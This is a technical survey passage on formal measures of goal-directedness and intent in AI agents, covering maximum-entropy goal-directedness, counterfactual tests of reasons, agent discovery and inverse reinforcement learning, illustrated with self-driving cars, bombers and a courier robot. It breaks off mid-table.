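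### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but uses random choice as the rival explanation. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it pursues a goal than by treating all its options as equally likely.

The difficulty is to say what "pursuing a goal" predicts about an agent that may be more or less competent. MacDermott and colleagues write the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score. For every average score that some policy can achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that score. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. These policies assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success, and in an MDP they closely resemble the noisy planners of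 Baker and colleagues, with one value of β for each level of success. The measure uses whichever of them predicts the agent best:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(*a* | *s*) − log 1/|*A*| ) ].

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ ranges over the maximally random policies for *U*, |*A*| is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two places where cheese may be, can tell which one has it, and goes the right way with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives the right way a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for an even guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes the right way scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. An agent that makes *n* two-way decisions without error scores *n* times as much. Ten such decisions score 6.93, the natural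 logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 1,024. They describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one.

MEG shares some properties with the intention quotient. Doubling all the scores in *U* or adding a constant to them doesn't change it. If the agent can't affect the outcome, MEG is 0, as is the scope of agency. But a small influence is enough for a full score. Suppose one action leads to a collision with probability 0.41 and another with 0.40, and a car always takes the first. MEG is 0.69 for each such decision, the same as if the first action made a collision certain and the second ruled it out, because the goal still predicts the choice perfectly. An error of 0.02 in the investigator's model could reverse which action appears worse. The agency threshold of Cano Córdoba and colleagues guards against this, and MEG needs some similar protection.

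An agent that does as badly as possible on a goal also gets the top score, because a policy that reliably avoids an outcome is as predictable as one that reliably pursues it. The car that always brakes at the crosswalk is therefore as "goal-directed" with respect to collisions as the one that always accelerates. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

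### Easy goals

They tested the measure in a simulation called CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them along the top edge are a cliff. A wind blows the agent one square further up than it meant to go with probability 0.3. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed the best policy each time:

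| Squares that count as the goal | MEG for that goal | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies are optimal, so anything that measures only closeness to the optimum would treat them alike. MEG for the real goal falls by more than half between one square and three. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when a goal is easy, many policies do well on it, and doing well says little about whether the agent was trying. (The paper describes a steady decrease, but the score rises slightly from three squares to four.)

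Suppose an agent picks one of ten doors. If only one door leads to the target event, an agent that wants the event always picks it and a random agent picks it one time in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 10. If nine doors lead to the event, an agent that wants it might pick each of them with probability 1/9, so the ratio for each is (1/9)/(1/10), or about 1.1. The quotient and the scope of agency are 1 in both cases, even though the likelihood ratios differ.

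The last column of the table answers a different question, how well *any* utility function over the grid squares can predict the policy. It stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. Its behaviour looks like a determined attempt to reach those squares in particular, and that narrower goal is harder to satisfy. An observer who didn't know the real goal would name the narrow one, and the behaviour would give her no reason to think otherwise. (The search can miss the best utility function, which is why the column starts below the known-goal figure.)

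In the other CliffWorld experiment, the agent sometimes acted at random. When it did so one time in ten, MEG for the real goal was 2.4, against 37.8 for the optimal policy. The drop is probably so large because the noisy planners in the measure rarely make serious mistakes, whereas an agent that errs at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. The best-fitting utility function still scored 26.1. Orseau and colleagues assume exactly this kind of random error, so their method would probably have penalised the agent much less. How strongly behaviour supports a goal can depend as much on the assumed pattern of mistakes as on the behaviour.

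MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent looks at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later. A driver who causes a crash for the insurance money would therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the crash as towards the money. This helps an investigator who can't follow events for years, but she can't tell from the score which of the two the driver wanted for its own sake.

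MEG also depends on which utility functions and variables the investigator chooses. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards taking the actions it takes, so a large MEG for "doing what it did" is not evidence of intent. An agent may also score low because the investigator left out the variable it cares about. The score describes behaviour only in the situations the agent usually meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and this leads them into different situations.

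### Policies drawn from a population

Finding the best-fitting goal for a policy is slow, and Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid it by asking where the policy is likely to have come from. One way to get a policy is to pick an action at random for every state. Another is to invent a random reward function and take a near-optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

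*G*(π) = *P*(π | chosen for a random reward) / *P*(π | chosen at random).

This is again a likelihood ratio, but the goal hypothesis now covers every reward function at once. In a variant, only a few states carry rewards, which favours policies that plan further ahead. Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies in each way and train a classifier to tell them apart, which avoids having to compute the two probabilities. If the classifier gives a policy a probability of 0.8 of having been chosen for a reward, *G* is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

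They generated 10,000 small decision problems with 10 states and 4 actions, solved half of them and filled in the rest at random. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay where it was, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that kept moving and kept their options open looked more goal-directed. Such clues favour some goals over others, though. A guard who wants to stay at his post would probably look aimless to this classifier, as he did to the efficiency score. (Xu and Rivera also tried a looser version on a language model, with two kinds of training signal in place of the two kinds of policy.)

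A high *G* suggests that the policy serves some reward but, like the measures of Pandžić and colleagues, doesn't identify the agent's goal.

### What the investigator has to add

A likelihood ratio is only as good as the rivals in it. Take the car that accelerates in both crosswalk states, and suppose there are three kinds of driver. The hostile one always accelerates. The hurried one does so nine times in ten at each decision, and the careful one does so one time in twenty. All the figures here are invented:

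| Driver | Prior | Probability of accelerating twice | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| hostile | 0.001 | 1 | 0.006 |
| hurried | 0.199 | 0.81 | 0.982 |
| careful | 0.800 | 0.0025 | 0.012 |

The car's quotient is 1, yet the probability that its driver was hostile is 0.6%. The behaviour almost rules out a careful driver but barely distinguishes a hostile driver from a hurried one. If the investigator leaves out the hurried driver and adds his prior probability to the careful driver's, the probability of hostility rises to 29%, even though the car's behaviour is the same.

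Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute the quotient without any view on how common hostile cars are or what other goals a car might have, which makes it easier to agree on. But the quotient doesn't account for how often a car in a hurry would score as high.

The rival methods also need a list of possible goals, a prior over those goals and a noise model, which describes how the agent errs. Each is open to dispute. The prior is the most obvious problem, since nobody knows how many self-driving cars have the goal of hitting people. An investigator can report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to whoever decides the case, but she still has to choose the list of goals. The noise model may be the hardest to defend, because behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both an agent's goal and the errors it makes in pursuing it.

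An investigator could combine the two approaches by training many cars with known aims, measuring the quotient of each, and recording how often each kind passes 0.75. If 60% of the hostile cars and 3% of the hurried ones passed, a pass would favour hostility over hurry by a likelihood ratio of 20. The quotient would then be a test result with known error rates. This method requires many cars that resemble the one under investigation, and someone has to choose which aims to train into them.

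Likelihoods also show which further scenarios are worth running. Another hundred scenarios in which both hostile and hurried cars accelerate would barely change the odds between them. A more useful scenario is one in which the pedestrian steps back onto the pavement, so that the car can hit him only by swerving. If a hostile car would swerve nine times in ten and the other two kinds one time in a thousand, a single swerve raises the probability of hostility from 0.6% to about 85%.

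## Intent shown by what would change the choice

If a pedestrian steps back onto the pavement, a car that was trying to hit him swerves after him, while a car that was accelerating to save time drives on, because it can still save time with nobody in the road. Some researchers think that intent consists in this kind of difference. On their view, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is one of its reasons for acting. The test is whether the agent would have made the same choice if its action had not affected the outcome.

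In the counterfactual test of reasons, we ask whether an agent would still act the same way if its action made no difference to the suspected goal. Suppose the pedestrian will be hit whatever the car does. A car that was accelerating only to hit him no longer has a reason to accelerate, while a car in a hurry accelerates as before.

The scenarios that Cano Córdoba and colleagues generated are counterfactual in a different sense, because they were used to measure the same policy again in conditions that gave the car more influence over the collision. The test of reasons removes that influence. Once the collision is settled, P_max equals P_min, so the scope of agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined. The evidence of intent is instead whether the agent now chooses something else.

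### Two bombers

Bratman discussed two bomber pilots who do the same thing for different reasons. Both know that their bombs will destroy a munitions factory and kill the civilians living beside it. The strategic bomber wants to destroy the factory, and the deaths are a by-product, whereas the terror bomber wants to kill the civilians to demoralise the enemy.

Here are some invented utilities, with the enemy demoralised if and only if the civilians die:

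| Consequence | Strategic bomber | Terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| factory destroyed | +100 | 0 |
| enemy demoralised | 0 | +100 |
| civilians killed | −20 | −20 |
| flying the mission | −5 | −5 |

Each pilot gets 75 from bombing and 0 from staying at base, so both bomb. Bombing makes the deaths certain and staying at base prevents them, so both pilots have an intention quotient of 1 and a scope of agency of 1 for the deaths. A likelihood ratio doesn't distinguish the pilots either, since both were certain to bomb.

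Now suppose that one of the consequences will come about anyway. Bombing is still worth 75 to each pilot, but the value of staying at base changes:

| What will happen anyway | Staying, strategic bomber | Staying, terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| the civilians die | −20 | 80 |
| the factory is destroyed | 100 | 0 |

If the civilians are going to die anyway, the terror bomber stays at base, because the enemy will be demoralised without his flying. The strategic bomber still flies. If the factory is going to be destroyed anyway, the strategic bomber stays at base and the terror bomber still flies. By this test, the terror bomber intends the deaths and the strategic bomber intends the destruction of the factory. The terror bomber doesn't want the deaths for their own sake, since they count as a loss of 20 for him too, but the test identifies intended means as well as ends.

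### The definition in symbols

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make the test precise with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Fixing a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and recomputing everything that depends on it. This is why fixing the deaths in the example also demoralised the enemy. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of model and circumstances it considers possible, and a utility to each way the world could turn out.

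Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of action *a*. Write EU(*a′* | *O* as under *a*) for the expected utility of doing *a′* instead, while every variable in the set *O* takes the value that *a* would have given it. REF(*a*), the reference set, contains the alternatives with which one compares *a*. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O′*, containing *O*, for which

EU(*a*) ≤ max over *a′* in REF(*a*) of EU(*a′* | *O′* as under *a*),

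and no smaller part of *O′* satisfies the same inequality.

This means that once the variables in *O′* are settled, some alternative is at least as good as what the agent did, and that settling fewer of them would not be enough. The second condition excludes by-products. If both the factory's destruction and the deaths are settled, the strategic bomber gets 80 by staying, which is more than the 75 he gets by bombing. But if only the factory's destruction is settled, he gets 100 by staying, so the deaths are not needed in the set.

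The definition uses a set of outcomes because an agent may have two reasons, each of which is enough on its own. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Under a test that fixed one outcome at a time, he would therefore count as intending neither death. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only when both deaths are fixed, so the smallest set contains both and he intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, the smallest set would contain only Rufus's death.

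This test identifies the variables the agent wants to influence but not the values it wants them to have. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, nobody would say the surgeon intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that, of the values the agent thinks its action could produce, it intends the one with the highest expected utility. They admit that this fits ordinary speech badly when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but it would be odd to say he intends to.

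### Outcomes that the agent can influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition but reject its second step. Their objection concerns a recommender system. In a version with invented numbers, an app gets one unit of utility for every hour a user watches. If it recommends something she likes, she watches for an hour, and otherwise she doesn't watch. One night in ten she falls asleep with the app running, and it plays for eight hours whatever it recommended.

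The app recommends things the user likes, which can lead to one hour of viewing or to eight. Eight hours is the better outcome, so under the 2018 definition the app intends the eight hours, even though it can't influence whether they happen. Under the same definition, it doesn't intend the single hour, which is the reason for its choice.

Ward and colleagues replace the second step by fixing outcomes only in some settings. A setting is a full specification of everything that chance decides, such as whether the user falls asleep. For each variable *Y* in a set that includes the outcome in question, they look for a set of settings *w*_Y such that

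EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ | each *Y* as under π in the settings *w*_Y),

where π is the agent's policy and π′ is an alternative from the reference set. Both the set of variables and the sets of settings must be as small as possible.

The app's policy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, and recommending things she dislikes is worth 0.8. Guaranteeing the hour of viewing on the nights when she stays awake raises the alternative's value to 1.7, which satisfies the inequality. The nights when she falls asleep add nothing to this increase, so the smallest set leaves them out. The app therefore intends the hour of viewing but not the eight hours.

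The later definition also concerns whole policies, while the earlier one concerns single actions. In both, "what the action would do" means what the agent believes it would do.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. They also show that in a causal diagram, an intended outcome always lies on a path from the agent's decision to something it values. The terror bomber's diagram has such a path from the bombing through the deaths to the demoralised enemy. The strategic bomber's diagram also has a path through the deaths to something he values, because he would prefer the civilians to live. He does not intend the deaths, so such a path is necessary for intent but not sufficient.

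### Systems that would have acted differently

All of this assumes that the system acts for reasons. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a related test to decide whether it does. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably charge something else. For this reason, they object to Orseau and colleagues' method, which considers only what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent.

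The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this chooses left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way instead has the same effect, because choosing left then usually takes it right.

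A further experiment shows which of these things the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the floor was, so its position mattered only as a means. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, something an agent values, or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and never changes its policy without a reason.

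The labels depend on which variables the investigator measures. If she leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the algorithm labels being in the right-hand square as what the mouse values.

A more serious limitation for the self-driving car is that a change can alter an agent's choice only if the agent can take that change into account. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers do form an agent together, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. A trained policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, but its training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

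An investigator therefore has two ways to find out what the car would have done if accelerating had no effect on the collision. She can make the change visible in the car's sensor readings, which works only if the network learned to respond to changes of that kind. Or she can train a new network in the altered world, which shows what the training process selected for but not necessarily what the original network was doing at the time.

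### Tests on a game-playing agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that uses only behaviour, so the investigator doesn't need to know the agent's utilities. The investigator fixes an outcome at the value it had under the agent's policy and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, and fixing less would not have changed it, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with their first definition when the agent maximises expected utility under every possible intervention and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better.

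Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on that version ran to the end even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its policy, so it had not been running to the end to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Both agents would have looked equally purposeful on the standard levels. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, so the first agent's result strictly shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for running to the end.

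Their other subject was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They wrote a prompt, recorded the answer, added words that settled some outcome, and counted it as a change of policy if the new answer had a different meaning:

| Situation | What the added words settled | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| user may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | an ambulance is on the way | from "call for help" to advice to chew the aspirin |
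| model has the goal of making the user say "banana" | the user has said "banana" | it stops hinting |
| same goal | the user has said "apple" | none, it goes on hinting at bananas |
| user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | the user already knows how to make it | from translating to refusing |

By the behavioural definition, the model intended the user to get emergency help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple". In a variant of the banana task, the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model first steered the user towards "monkey" and then, once the user had said it, towards "banana", as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to getting them to say "banana".

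In the last row of the table, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or it may have recognised this all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive openly. In either case, the added sentence changed how the model interpreted or weighed the request, as well as settling an outcome.

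The same could be true of the other prompts, because a language model's answer can depend on small details of wording. The "apple" prompt is a useful control because it adds a similar sentence that settles something other than the suspected goal. But Ward and colleagues print only one exchange for each prompt, don't report how many times they ran it or how often each answer occurred, and call the tests demonstrations. A stronger test would run each prompt many times and check whether the answer changes more often when the added sentence settles the suspected goal than when it settles something irrelevant.

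### How people judge means and side effects

People's moral judgements depend on which effects they think an agent intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give an example in which you raise your hand just as someone gets up from her chair, and you hit her. People may blame you more if you meant to hit her than if you were trying to answer a question.

Psychologists often study this with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the person there. People judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop version, although it kills one person and saves five in both versions.

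*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) explains this with an earlier form of the test, which uses a diagram of the agent's decision. Some of the outcomes are deleted from the diagram to see whether the best policy changes. On the ordinary side track, deleting everything that happens to the one person leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agent doesn't intend to hit or kill him. On the loop, deleting the impact changes the best policy, because nothing else would stop the trolley, so the agent intends to hit him. Deleting only his death leaves the best policy unchanged, because the trolley would stop even if he survived, so the agent doesn't intend to kill him.

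An observer usually doesn't know the agent's utilities and has to infer them. In one case from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, someone diverts a trolley away from one stranger and towards two. People find this highly impermissible and conclude that he intended to kill the two. If the one person is his brother, they find the same act permissible and conclude that he was putting his family first. The researchers model this inference by drawing many possible sets of values from a prior, working out what an agent with each set would do, and keeping the sets that lead to the observed act. The model's probability that the agent intended harm is the proportion of the remaining sets under which he would intend it.

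Their model then converts this probability into a permissibility score between 0 and 1. With their parameters, an act scores 0.89 if there is no chance of harmful intent, 0.20 if the chance is even, and 0.01 if harmful intent is certain. An even chance of harmful intent is therefore enough to make an act look mostly impermissible in this part of the model. The full model averages this score with a second one based on the number of lives saved. They tested the full model in a large study that varied who was on each track and how many people were there.

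A well-known experiment is harder to reconcile with the test. Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003) describes a company chairman who starts a new programme only to make money. He knows it will also affect the environment and doesn't care. The programme harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. Knobe found that 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. A second pair of stories with the same structure gave similar results.

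The counterfactual test gives the same result for both versions. The chairman would still start the programme to make money if the environment were going to be harmed, or helped, whatever he did. Both effects are therefore by-products that he did not intend.

One reply is that the test is meant to capture only the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues say this is what they are defining, and philosophers distinguish it from doing something intentionally. One can consistently say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but not with the intention of harming it. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. If the difference comes from the concept, no test that ignores whether an outcome is good or bad can match the ordinary use of "intentionally".

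This matters for anyone checking a measure of intent against public opinion, as Cano Córdoba's thesis suggests doing with the intention quotient. People might say that a car hit someone intentionally partly because the victim was harmed. Asking people what the car was trying to do, and including harmless outcomes among the test cases, would reduce the risk of harm influencing their answers.

### Unknown utilities

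The definitions based on beliefs and utilities need information that an investigator seldom has. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real agents don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes a lot of computation. The developers of a self-driving car do write down a reward function for training, but it may not describe what the trained car pursues. For example, training rewarded the first CoinRun agent for getting the coin, and anyone who took that reward as the agent's utility would have wrongly concluded that it intended to get the coin.

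An investigator can infer the agent's utilities from its behaviour, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do, but the result then depends on the priors and noise model used in inverse planning. The behavioural version doesn't use utilities, but it requires the investigator to control the outcome. An investigator cannot, for example, guarantee the deaths of a town's civilians to test whether a pilot would then stay at home.

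A simulator makes the control easier, but it is still hard to fix one outcome without changing anything else. An investigator might make the collision certain by adding a second car that is about to hit the pedestrian. A car that was only hurrying would probably brake for the second car, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it had been accelerating to hit the pedestrian. She could guard against this by also running a version in which the second car is just as close but will stop in time. It is much better evidence of intent if the car under investigation brakes only when the collision is certain, rather than in both versions, which would show that it is reacting to traffic.

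### Backup causes

Searching for sets of outcomes deals with Louis's two victims. It can also deal with a backup cause, as in a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith, so Smith would have died either way. Suppose that Jones knows this, that Smith's death is worth 10 to him, that poisoning costs him 1 and that shooting would cost him 3:

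| What is settled | Value to Jones of not poisoning |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7 |
| Smith dies | 7 |
| Black does nothing | 0 |
| Smith dies and Black does nothing | 10 |

Poisoning is worth 9, and only the last row reaches that value. The smallest set therefore contains both Smith's death and Black's inaction, so Jones intends the death. This seems right, but it conflicts with Ward and colleagues' corollary that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have happened whatever it did. Their own definition gives the same answer here as the earlier definition, so the corollary appears to need an exception for cases with a backup.

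In other cases the definition gives the wrong result. A student values good grades at 10 and the job they lead to at another 10, while studying lowers her utility by 1. Settling the grades also settles the job, so the smallest set contains only the grades, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Settling the accomplishment and the job together removes her reason to study, but settling either alone does not, so she now intends both. However, a modeller would know to add this variable only if he already thought that the student intended to get the job.

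A similar problem arises in the loop trolley case. If the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for his death, the agent intends only to hit him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the person without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the model. A terror bomber's lawyer could use this dependence on the model to argue that the bomber needed the civilians only to appear dead.

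### The choice of alternatives

The reference set can change the answer too. Suppose someone can save two strangers, Tom and Jim, but ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep the shoes dry, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 to him, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1 for time and trouble. Saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he saves George.

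If the alternative is doing nothing, his only intention was to save George, because he would have got 10 by doing nothing if George had been safe anyway. If the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to keep his shoes dry, because he would have rescued the two if the shoes had been safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the alternatives that seem appropriate from various points of view, such as the default action and the action society regards as moral. They accept that people may disagree about which these are.

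Including every alternative in the reference set can hide an agent's intent. Suppose a hostile driver can hit the pedestrian equally well by accelerating or by swerving, and he accelerates. If the reference set includes swerving, some alternative is as good as what he did before any outcome is settled, so the smallest set is empty and, by the 2018 definition, he intends nothing. If braking is the only alternative, he intends the collision. The investigator therefore has to choose the alternatives, as with the policies that set P_min and P_max, but here adding one more way of hitting the pedestrian can remove the finding of intent.

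## When several goals share the same best policy

Much of what an agent brings about efficiently is a by-product of something else that it was doing efficiently. Suppose a courier robot can carry a parcel across a building by any of three routes, two of which pass a vase:

| Route | Minutes | Probability of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 |
| B | 6 | 0.3 |
| C | 8 | 0 |

The robot takes route A and breaks the vase. Its only decision is the choice of route, where P_agent and P_max are both 0.9 and P_min is 0. Its intention quotient for breaking the vase is therefore 1, and its scope of agency is 0.9. Both figures pass the thresholds of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, so under their procedure this would count as evidence of intentional behaviour without generating any counterfactual scenarios.

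But A is also the fastest route, so a robot that aimed only to deliver the parcel quickly, regardless of the vase, would have taken it too. The likelihood ratio between the two aims is 1, since a robot with either aim was certain to take A.

### Moving the vase

An investigator might repeat the delivery with a sturdier vase, which breaks with probability 0.6 on route A, 0.2 on B and 0 on C. A robot with either aim would still take A, so the new scenario doesn't help distinguish the two aims.

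Suppose she moves the vase instead, so that the robot breaks it with probability 0 on A, 0.9 on B and 0.3 on C. A hurried robot still takes A, while a robot that wants the vase broken switches to B:

| Vase | Scope of agency | Quotient, hurried robot | Quotient, vase-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| sturdier | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| moved | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

This only requires the investigator to put the two aims in conflict, whereas the formal test of reasons requires someone to fix in advance what happens to the vase.

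She can still obscure the result by averaging it with the others. If she runs the original delivery, two with sturdier vases and one with the vase moved, the hurried robot scores 1, 1, 1 and 0. Its average is 0.75, which is just enough for her to conclude that it had the intent.

### Whether the published rule allows this test

Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an automatically generated trace to end in the target event, but the trace need only be possible for some robot, not necessarily the one under examination. If the model records only that the robot set off and that the vase broke, the rule admits the scenario with the moved vase, because a robot on route B could have broken it. The hurried robot never breaks the vase in that scenario and scores 0 on it.

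A more detailed model records where the robot is at each step. The method used in the crosswalk experiment keeps these positions fixed, so the robot in the generated trace would have to be on route A, where it can no longer break the vase. This rule therefore excludes the one scenario that would have cleared the hurried robot.

The paper's other two methods are less restrictive. In one, an expert can ask what the robot would have done if the vase had stood beside route B, and the scenario doesn't have to end in a breakage. The other, based on distances between states, does have that condition. But the printed formula applies it to the last state of the *actual* trace, which ends in the event anyway, so read literally it excludes nothing. If the formula was meant to refer to the generated trace, a journey along route B would qualify only if its states counted as close enough to those on route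 A.

Dropping the requirement would be simpler, since the investigator can just as well measure the quotient at the start of a journey that ends with the vase intact.

### Robots with mixed aims

A robot may care about both time and the vase. Suppose that a broken vase is worth *w* minutes to it, with *w* negative if it would rather keep the vase whole. In the original building, the routes are worth

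A: −4 + 0.9*w*,  B: −6 + 0.3*w*,  C: −8.

Route A is best whenever *w* is above about −3.3. Even a robot that considers a broken vase as bad as a three-minute delay takes A, and it gets a quotient of 1 for breaking the vase.

After the move, A is worth −4, B is worth −6 + 0.9*w* and C is worth −8 + 0.3*w*. The robot switches to B only if *w* is above about 2.2, so a robot that takes A both times has *w* between about −3.3 and 2.2. This range includes robots that would like the vase broken, but not enough to spend two extra minutes on it. Under the formal test of reasons, any robot with *w* above zero originally intended to break the vase as well as to save time. A score of 0 with the vase moved therefore rules out a strong wish to break the vase, but not a weak one.

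The test also can't distinguish an end from a means. Suppose another robot earns points for sweeping up broken china and values those points far more than its time. It takes the route most likely to break the vase, just as a robot that wants the vase broken for its own sake would. To tell them apart, the investigator has to remove the sweeper's reason to break the vase, for example by locking away the broom. The sweeper then takes the fastest route, while the other robot still tries to break the vase.

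### Many rewards for one policy

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, a task they call inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If rewards depend only on the state the agent is in, a policy π is optimal when, for every state *s* and action *a*,

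Σ *P*(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*) · *V*(*s′*) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *V*(*s′*).

Here *V*(*s′*) is the total reward the agent can expect from *s′* onwards if it follows its policy. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equation. Under this condition, the chosen action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

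*V* is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy and the environment. So if two reward functions satisfy the condition, their sum does too, as does any positive multiple of either. For the courier, "be quick" and "break the vase" both make A the best route, so every mixture of them does too. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because every policy then earns the same total and is optimal.

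When several reward functions fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell prefer the one under which that policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but it can be wrong. If each aim is scored so that the best route gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the routes score 1, 0.5 and 0 for speed, and 1, 0.33 and 0 for breaking the vase. Route A beats the next-best route by 0.5 on speed and by 0.67 on breakage, so anyone applying the rule would conclude that the robot wanted to break the vase. They would conclude the same about any robot that took A, including one programmed only to hurry.

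### What remains open with perfect data

More observations of the same situation don't solve the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an observer with unlimited data could still not determine. For an optimal policy, they give a recipe that generates every other reward function with the same best actions. First assign any number Ψ(*s*) to each state as its value. Then choose rewards *R* so that, for every action *a*,

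E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ · Ψ(*s′*)] ≤ Ψ(*s*),

with equality for the best actions and only for those. E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The other actions can fall short of Ψ(*s*) by any amount. An optimal courier that takes A therefore doesn't even reveal whether it would prefer B or C as its second choice.

An observer who has only a log of the agent's journeys knows even less, because the rewards in places the agent never visited could be almost anything, as long as going there wouldn't have been worthwhile.

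Occasional mistakes reveal more, provided that the agent makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Suppose that two robots choose routes by the rule Baker and colleagues use, with β = 1. One loses a point for every minute, and the other gains 3.33 points if the vase breaks and doesn't care about time. Over 1,000 deliveries in the original building, they would take these routes on average:

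| Robot | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurried | 867 | 117 | 16 |
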